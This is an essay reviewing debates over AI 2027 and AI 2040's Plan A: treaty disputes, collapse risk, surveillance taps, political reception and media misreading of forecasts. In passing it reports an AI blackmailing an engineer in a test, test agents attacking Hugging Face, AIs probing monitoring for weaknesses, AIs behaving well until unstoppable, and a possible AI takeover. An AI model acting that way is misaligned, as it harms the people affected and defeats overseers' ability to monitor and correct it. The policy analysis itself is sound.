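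Publishing research would be much harder to agree on. Ng and Chan (2026) reported in July that American politicians and companies, including Anthropic, were accusing Chinese developers of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities. Beijing called the charge groundless. Plan A would require these American companies to publish their methods for everyone, including their Chinese rivals.

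The United States and China are more likely to sign a gradual agreement, but it might not reach limits on training before somebody builds superintelligence. Friedman doesn't say how long his steps would take.

### Settling disputes

Plan A describes one dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results with continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while it works and would be very profitable. But regulators judge an AI by studying it before release, and that judgement is unreliable if the AI then changes. Chinese regulators think continual learning is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In the scenario, countries generally ban a practice once most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

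1a3orn calls this half a deal. The proposal describes in detail how each side could destroy the other's data centres but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow, and 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have regular Cuban Missile Crises. 1a3orn argues that agreements usually exist to narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes was meant to do for trade. A government about to let a rival threaten much of its economy will want to know what happens between the first complaint and the destruction of its data centres.

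The authors had debated how much structure to include and still thought they had chosen well. They invited 1a3orn to propose something better, and said that open research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation even if countries had to improvise in each case. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing, because a deal that let a rival cripple their economies would create a concrete and definite danger, while the danger from AI is still vague and uncertain.

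The rival could also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. 1a3orn imagines a scenario in which China depends less on AI chips than America does and starts the mutual destruction to gain an advantage. China might in turn worry about an unstable American president.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also shows how hard it would be to know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can detect it. 1a3orn asks readers to imagine that the only sign of a launch was a consensus among experts notorious for disagreeing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) had made a similar criticism of an earlier proposal to deter countries from racing to superintelligence.

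Some violations would be less ambiguous. Inspectors can tell when a guard turns them away, when someone has disconnected a monitoring device or when 50,000 chips are missing. The two governments could reserve destruction for cases like these and use a slower procedure for disputes about continual learning.

1a3orn thinks any procedure acceptable to America would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. Giving each country a veto would treat them equally, since a disputed method would stay banned until both approved it. This suits a plan meant to buy time, and no third country would cast the deciding vote. But either government could veto a harmless method because it helped the other's companies, so the rule would need to limit how often each could use its veto. Written rules also would not guarantee that the procedure kept working. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped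 hearing cases at the end of 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example agreement and a plan for introducing it in stages. Governments can object to particular clauses in such a draft, whereas with a story about a phone call they mostly have to guess what they would be signing.

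### What would happen if it collapsed

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A, but his main objection, raised in comments on a draft, is that the agreement slows software progress from about 2030 while letting companies keep adding chips. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study the fire safely. If the agreement later broke down, somebody could start an intelligence explosion with far more computing power than anyone had in 2030.

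His estimate uses the project's own figures. Computing power grows about fivefold a year until the start of 2033, a total of a little over 100-fold in three years. It then grows fivefold for one more year and about 1.6-fold in each of the next six, for a total of roughly another 100-fold. The authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

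| Year of collapse | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 5² = 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 5⁴ = 625 | 14 hours |

Nobody can check whether the factor of five would hold through four tenfold increases. If the factor were three, an explosion in 2040 would take about four and a half days, which is still far too short for a government to respond.

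Software would be dangerous too, because a country that left the deal could at once start using all the methods that companies had published and regulators had then banned. Davidson also expects many more companies and countries to have enough chips by then. Each would have a reason to try for superintelligence first, knowing that a rival might secretly reach it within a week.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is without the agreement. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it 100 times faster hardly changes the odds. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented a fast explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could greatly increase that risk.

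The proposal's main answer to this problem is the threat to destroy data centres. Davidson doubts it would work. Detecting a violation might take several days, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over, or the cheating country could have copied its new AI to another place. That country might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring, and troops ready to defend its data centres. The design also gets harder with more than two powers. If some European data centres were within reach of America and others within reach of China, America would have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

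He is most worried that governments would decide not to carry out the threat. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation keeps the peace by deterring America from attacking Russia. Under Plan A, fear of losing its own data centres might deter China from destroying America's if America cheated, which would let the cheating succeed.

Retaliation would also weaken China's position relative to America. In 2040 China has 20% of the world's computing power and America has 35%. If only the chips in storage survived, China would have 8% and America 80%, so China would fall from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it. These figures count against 1a3orn's fear that China would start the destruction to get ahead, unless having an economy that relied on fewer chips mattered more than having chips.

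Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough, since factories could soon replace the chips and robots could soon rebuild the factories. Each government would have to allow most of its physical economy to be destroyed. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied against controls on chip exports, and expects the pressure against this destruction to be orders of magnitude greater.

He suggests that governments could eventually let very reliable AIs bomb data centres without asking a human. This would make the threat more believable but give AIs control of weapons before the handover planned for 2040. It would also make false alarms more dangerous. Friedman already fears that a government might strike first in response to a false alarm, because unlike nuclear submarines, the data centres can't survive an attack and strike back.

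Davidson leans towards reversing Plan A's approach by first banning new data centres and chip factories while companies slowly improve their software. People could add chips later if they found that safe, whereas changing course under Plan A would require destroying enormously valuable equipment. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion on LessWrong favoured a similar plan to restrict the chip supply, and thought it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

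The authors prefer hardware because of their principle of reversibility, so both sides want progress that people can undo. The authors are right that chips are physically easier to take back than ideas, and Davidson is probably right about what politicians would do. He admits his approach has serious drawbacks. Better software leaks to secret projects more easily, and it might produce AIs whose reasoning people can't read, while large models with readable reasoning are probably safer. He isn't sure which approach is better.

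Davidson also worries about who would win a race if the agreement collapsed. Plan A would have given China the best algorithms and nearly as much computing power as America, and China already has more industry. He thinks Chinese dominance would probably lead to a single global dictator, though he considers this a smaller risk than the AI takeover that Plan A would help prevent. This is also Friedman's bargaining problem, because the concessions that might persuade China to sign would make Washington more afraid of a collapse.

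### Surveillance and state power

Plan A has inspectors attach taps to a data centre's optical cables to verify that it is only running approved AIs. 1a3orn points out that this would make it technically trivial for a government to read almost everything people do with AI, which in Plan A's scenario includes running businesses, designing products and planning election campaigns. People couldn't avoid the taps by running an advanced AI at home, because Plan A bans releasing new advanced models for anyone to download.

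Plan A does allow some private use of AI. Under zero data retention, a company promises to keep no record of what its customers ask. But the plan limits this service to older, weaker AIs and to computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide, or about one for every 80,000 people. Up to 100 million more could run under a weaker, "probabilistic" version of the promise. The limit for computing without any such promise is 100 billion, so if these limits were reached, fully private use would account for about a millionth of the total. 1a3orn also finds no mechanism that would stop either government from breaking the promise, although the plan includes elaborate ones to stop each from cheating the other.

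The authors said that Plan A would still work with much more private computing and without the ban on downloadable models. They argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how it was trained. They admitted that a government could drop the privacy rules, but said it could also do that under the other plans.

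Another commenter thought this missed the point, because the people in charge choose the plan, and for any plan that avoids concentrating power there is a nearly identical one that gives them more. The commenter saw no obvious reason for China to prefer Plan A to the same plan without the privacy rules, and thought the American government might not prefer it either. The two governments would watch each other closely for hidden chips, but neither would gain anything by protecting the other's citizens.

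Krier makes this objection about states in general. He says governments have caused far more of history's horrors than businesses have, and that Plan A treats concentration of power as something only AI companies do. In his view, the plan's inspections are designed to catch countries that break the deal and do little to prevent abuse by governments that comply.

The authors replied that he underestimates what governments can already do. An American president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to block the release of a model, and the government can look inside data centres. They argue that the taps spread power, because foreign governments and the public would see what only Washington can see now. A reader objected that using such powers does a president serious political damage and that the government might lose in court. This is a good objection,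 because an official who has to issue an order and defend it before a judge will read fewer people's messages than one with a permanent connection.

Publishing research limits companies more than it limits officials. Outsiders could partly check whether a developer had trained its AI to favour someone, but one author conceded that most of the training data would stay in a closed database that people could fully audit only by using other AIs. A reader who audits models would prefer access to the trained model itself, which Plan A keeps secret. Citizens couldn't use either kind of access to find out which of their conversations an official had read.

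Naam grants that Plan A is well meant, but thinks its restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the American constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He compares it to the well-intentioned programmes that led to oppression in the twentieth century. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and AIs that might want to harm people.

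Zvi calls the comparison hyperbolic. He argues that tax reporting, the war on drugs and the Covid restrictions already intrude on people's lives more than limits on computing would, and that America remains a largely free country. He is right about limits on how many chips a company may own, but less convincing about the taps, because a tax return shows the government far less than a record of everything someone has asked an AI.

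In a comment on the reply to Krier, one of the authors agreed that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are today, and called this a real downside for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly. More private computing would remove part of the problem, and the authors have said they could accept it. A court that both countries trusted to punish privacy violations would remove more of the problem, but China is unlikely to agree to one.

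### Waiting for clearer risks

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Zvi also quotes, objects to acting before anyone knows what the danger is. He asks what people could have learned from a pause in 2023 about making Anthropic's Mythos safe. So far, he says, AIs have become safer as they have become more capable, and he expects this to continue because customers want AIs that do as they are told. He thinks governments shouldn't weaken property rights and give new institutions a lot of power unless they have an extremely clear idea of the risks and the solutions.

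Larsen asked whether Tabarrok had read the scenario. Plan A recommends moving quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and pausing only then. Tabarrok answered that its first recommendation is still to buy time. He had some reason to read it that way, since in the story all new training also stops for a while in 2029, and Axios' *First look* (2026) described the plan as a call to "slow everything down". But his example from 2023 is a weak objection to this plan. Krier had likewise said that pausing at GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, would have left people knowing less about AI, and the authors agreed that researchers learn less if they pause too early.

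His argument about customers works for faults that customers notice. A company loses business if its AI deletes files or ignores instructions, but not if the AI behaves perfectly until nobody can stop it, which is the case the authors fear most. Zvi adds that people often don't pay to prevent harm that will mostly fall on others.

Governments that wait might also run out of time. The monitoring devices would take one or two years to develop. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only nine months after the first superhuman coder, so a government that waited for that coder before starting work would be too late. If progress is slow, as Naam and Narayanan expect, waiting would do little harm and Tabarrok is right.

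*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion, takes a position between his and the authors'. Its writers would like governments to be able to control the pace of AI research, but they aren't certain that the benefits would exceed the costs, especially if officials regulate badly. They argue that such control will be impossible unless preparation starts now. They want any measure to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow other work as little as possible.

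Developing devices that can verify what a data centre is doing might meet that standard, but moving America's data centres to Mongolia clearly wouldn't. People who share Naam's concerns would still see some risk in the devices, because a government could use them on its own citizens without signing a treaty. Naam already supports independent audits of AI companies, which would give outside experts practice at inspecting AI without giving a government access to everyone's conversations.

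## What the documents changed in public and political discussion

*AI 2027* reached an audience far beyond the forums where specialists argued about it. A few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited their website and 166,000 had watched their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They had also appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast Hard Fork and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. These figures are self-reported, and the number of visitors doesn't show how much they read.

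The Hungarian news site Qubit later wrote, in *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, that the scenario had spread rapidly and that people had argued about it in Washington. The best evidence for the Washington debate is a remark by Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his *New York Times* podcast, and a transcript circulates as Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Vance appeared on the same podcast soon afterwards and told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

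Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control. He didn't say that *AI 2027* had changed his mind. Saying he didn't know was softer than his remark at a summit in Paris that February that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety, but he was answering a different question.

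### What politicians cited

Twelve weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party discussed superintelligence at a hearing on competition with China (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of people fighting a rogue AI army. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, described the familiar race with China for wealth and military power and a second race towards superintelligence, which he called humanity against time. He wanted a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

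In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that another member of Congress, Nathaniel Moran, said AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development. Jack Clark of Anthropic testified that companies might be able to build something like "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

*AI 2027* raises these concerns, but the speakers gave other sources for them. Krishnamoorthi cited his film clip and a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a bunker. Beall mentioned warnings from prize-winning scientists. Neal Dunn asked about Anthropic's research, including a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer.

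Politicians have since become more worried. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, members moved from questions about chatbots and government data to fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. She cited engineers and scientists at AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton.

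The public evidence shows that *AI 2027* got the attention of at least one very senior politician, but not that it led to a law, a bill or an official policy. Its authors may have had more influence in private. They invite people who work on AI policy to play their war game, and officials who learned something from it would have no particular reason to mention it in a speech.

*AI 2040* is even harder to credit with political effects, because some of its ideas were already in circulation. At a hearing a year before Plan A came out, Beall suggested talks with China about verification, and Seth Moulton wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. OpenAI proposed its public wealth fund three months before Plan A proposed its dividend.

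### A warning about AI or about China

SE Gyges took Vice President Vance's answer as proof that *AI 2027* had failed, if its aim was to make the White House take a pause seriously. Vance had read it and still thought first about China.

SE Gyges blames the plot, in which Chinese AI is always misaligned and only American AI might be aligned, so keeping AI safe and making sure America wins become the same task. The race with China takes up most of the text, and Alexander's rewriting made it exciting, so a reader who wasn't already worried about alignment would remember the race. SE Gyges also finds the story overwhelmingly favourable to OpenAI, which would suit the company's investors too.

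Kokotajlo and colleagues state on the front page that their scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and add in a footnote that they hope it doesn't come true. SE Gyges replied that people receive it as a recommendation anyway.

One commenter thought this was unfair to both the scenario and Vance. The commenter argued that American officials had treated every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, and that getting a vice president not to rule out a pause was an impressive result for a single piece of writing. The June hearing supports the first point, since the speakers' belief in an AI race didn't depend on the scenario. The chairman opened the hearing by calling AI the space race of the twenty-first century, and the first witness warned that America could fail if it "took counsel of its fears" and slowed down.

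SE Gyges still has a point about how this audience responds to warnings. Krishnamoorthi went straight from machines escaping human control to the danger that China would dominate AGI. If a politician already thinks this way, a story in which Chinese spies steal an American model is more likely to reinforce that thinking than to change it.

Other critics suspect the AI industry's motives more generally. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the magazine Prospect, argues that the industry imposed the story of human extinction. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, mentions a nearly opposite suspicion, that AI companies talk about danger as an excuse to spend less on data centres. Neither theory fits Kokotajlo very well. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he stood to lose shares worth about $2 million. The company later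 let him keep them.

### How a likely year became a firm prediction

The *New York Times* ran Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Alexander had already explained on Astral Codex Ten that 2027 was only the most likely year, but people who saw only the headline or the paper's title wouldn't know that. *AI 2027* did not carry a clarification on its front page until 22 November 2025.

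The clarification didn't prevent another misunderstanding. When the team published its new model at the end of December, several newspapers reported that the end of humanity had been delayed. The AI Futures Project replied in January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists errors in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. Some had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. Others had attributed to Kokotajlo the dates that the model's website showed by default, which were based on Lifland's inputs.

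The most common error was comparing the old mode with a result from the new model's median inputs. A forecaster might, for example, consider 2027 the most likely year but have a median of 2029. If she publishes the mode one year and the median the next, a newspaper could report a two-year delay even though she hasn't changed her mind.

The authors had changed their minds, however. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported a delay of about three years. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved about two and a half years later since April 2025, and Lifland's about three and a half, so the Independent's figure was about right, although the comparison behind it was wrong. The team conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first.

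The expert in the Independent's headline was Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who wasn't a member of the team and disagrees with its timeline. He said AI could be humanity's last technology if nobody works out how to align it and make it safe, but the editors left that condition out of the headline.

Whether a news story presents the forecasts as delayed also depends on the starting date the reporter chooses. In 2018, Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median AGI date of around 2070, and by the end of 2020 the median was about 2030. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" when the team's dates moved earlier again.

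Similar mistakes continued in other languages. In October 2026, the Turkish daily Sözcü announced in the headline of *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* that "it" would begin in 2028. In the article, Kokotajlo gives about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029 and expects mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030. The editors seem to have used the earliest year of that range.

The article also gives his estimate of a 70% chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as extinction, while Qubit reports that members of the team put the chance of literal extinction from misaligned AI at 10% to 30%. Both figures can be accurate, because AIs could take over without killing everyone. But people who read only one of the articles will get a very different idea of what the team believes from people who read only the other.

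Part of the trouble is that many people don't think probabilities apply to events like these. In one exchange in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, the writer tries to explain a disagreement with a journalist this way. Rationalists assign probabilities to things that have never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, while other people may reserve them for weather or baseball, where anyone can count results over many days or games. A reporter who thinks like that has little use for the difference between a modal and a median forecast, and will look for the predicted date.

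### Plan A as a pause

The AI Futures Project wrote in its launch post for Plan A that summaries wouldn't do it justice, but most people were going to learn about it through summaries. Axios summarised it as slowing everything down, and Semafor as a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry builds "some scaffolding" for safety.

These descriptions leave out most of the story, including the years of AI progress after the pause. Semafor's writer, however, noticed how much growth the plan includes and wondered whether a message about prosperity would persuade more people than fear had. Kokotajlo answered that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. He expected to annoy many people with "clumsy framing" and hoped more skilful communicators would turn the plan into something inspiring.

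A forecast such as *AI 2027* can be useful even if nobody likes it, but *AI 2040* recommends a plan, Plan A, that two governments would have to adopt. Even sympathetic summaries can get an important part of the plan wrong. Sözcü covers the delay, the openness and the payments in three short points, but says the money goes to people who lose their jobs. Under Plan A every citizen receives it, which is a large part of the plan's appeal to voters.

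### How worried the public is

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected most people to remain fairly calm. They predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. The presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought they were underestimating how strongly people would react to AIs that can hack on their own.

The reasons given for the low figure were that AI's most frightening abilities would stay secret and that a problem's share of answers to the Gallup question is hard to raise, even when the problem worries many people. Climate change, for example, had received 1% the month before.

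Secrecy has turned out to be the weaker reason. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face, and the public learned about it within days. The second reason has held up better. When the team graded its predictions for 2025, the survey it was using showed no rise in concern about AI, so it had, if anything, overestimated concern. But the grading came before the attack, and the prediction itself isn't due until 2027.

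People could dislike what AI companies are doing even if the score were low, because someone can disapprove of OpenAI and still name the cost of living as the country's main problem. The same post put OpenAI's net approval at −24, meaning that many more people disapproved of the company than approved.

### What a quiet 2027 should cost

By November 2026 the team expected AIs to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, which made the year in the title a serious forecast again. Others had also warned about that year. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency. He thinks there is a risk that a swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and even succeed.

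Anthropic separately predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls for more precision and for predictions of what should happen along the way. Politicians who remember hearing about 2027 may be thinking of Clark's testimony rather than the scenario.

Zvi expects some people to call everyone who took 2027 seriously "discredited" if the year passes quietly. He says a few are already preparing to do this, partly to scare others out of giving such warnings.

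His comparison with Nate Silver's forecast for the 2016 election, which implied only a small loss of credibility, is easy to check with numbers. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives an event a much higher probability than the other. By Bayes' rule, if the event doesn't happen, trust in the first forecaster becomes

(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (1 − q)),

where p is the first forecaster's probability and q is the rival's. Silver gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance, and the table compares him with a rival who gave 1%. For AI, it uses the 35% to 65% range that the team gave for AIs better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028, with an invented sceptic who gives 5%.

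| First forecaster | Rival | Trust in the first if it doesn't happen | If it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver on Trump: 29% | 1% | 42% | 97% |
| Lowest forecast in the team: 35% | 5% | 41% | 88% |
| Highest forecast in the team: 65% | 5% | 27% | 93% |

Zvi's comparison is therefore fair to anyone who gave 35%. Someone who gave 65% should lose more than twice as much trust, but not all of it.

Repeated misses would reduce trust in the forecaster much more than a single miss. If the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance each year for three years, the sceptic gives it 5% each year, and it never happens, trust in the forecaster falls from 50% to about 13%. The team can reasonably revise its dates as evidence comes in, but it can't keep expecting the event within a year and blame bad luck each time.

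All of this is about timing, and a quiet 2027 would be very little evidence about whether AIs better than top experts would be dangerous once they existed. Lunt's fear that people would come to see alignment research like the 2012 apocalypse applies to readers who don't separate the question of timing from the question of danger, and many probably won't.

The *AI 2027* team made public bets in 2025. One, with Diego Basch for $100 on each side, is on whether a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028. Another, with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, is on whether *AI 2027* will prove as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Some members of an agreed panel that includes Philip Tetlock will judge the second bet as of April 2028. People on both sides should find that verdict harder to dismiss than the team's own grades.

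Zvi advises people to prepare for both possibilities. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs several more years, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

### Why outsiders are unconvinced

Many people dismissed these warnings before 2027. The day after the November forecast came out, the blogger Alex Wennerberg asked why in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). He accepted that the forecasters meant what they said, and wanted to know why they had so much trouble convincing other people of that. He didn't try to judge whether the forecasts were right. At a recent book talk, he had asked why campaigners against extinction had so little to do with protesters against data centres, and the audience laughed.

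Wennerberg mostly blames the forecasters' tone. They wrote that humanity would be in "a very bad position" and illustrated this with charts. In the middle of a long and careful post, Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved or unable to live normally within a year at perhaps 20%. Wennerberg says most people who believed this would be terrified. He contrasts the researchers with Stop AI, a protest group whose sincerity nobody doubts, though people may think its members are mad. Some of them have been arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates.

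Apparent detachment explains some of the disbelief, but Kokotajlo is a poor example of it. He said the new forecast left him "scared, sad, and angry", and he had earlier risked $2 million. A frantic version of *AI 2027* might have convinced more people that its authors were sincere, but fewer that they were careful.

Wennerberg also suspects that the forecasters enjoy the apocalypse a little. Plan A ends with people drinking champagne at an End of the World party while they wait for superintelligence. Plan S, the shutdown, gets a few short paragraphs in which life goes on as usual. He thinks the forecasters find the shutdown dull. Their stated objection was that it would probably collapse, but Wennerberg is right that they put far more work into imagining Plan A than Plan S, and readers can't take much interest in the shutdown when nobody has described it properly.

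Other writers think the audience matters more than the tone. Robbins (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. He recalls an archbishop of York who preached in 1014 that the world was nearing its end, while the English were suffering attacks by Viking armies.

The Breakthrough Journal writers have spent much of their careers arguing with environmentalists who predicted catastrophe, and they distrust precise-looking estimates of doom. They want people to examine the paths to disaster and the assumptions and mathematics behind the estimates. *AI 2027* gives them much more to examine than a bare probability would, because it describes a path month by month and comes with published code. Readers who shared the writers' distrust found a bug and a misleading graph, and the authors corrected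 their work.
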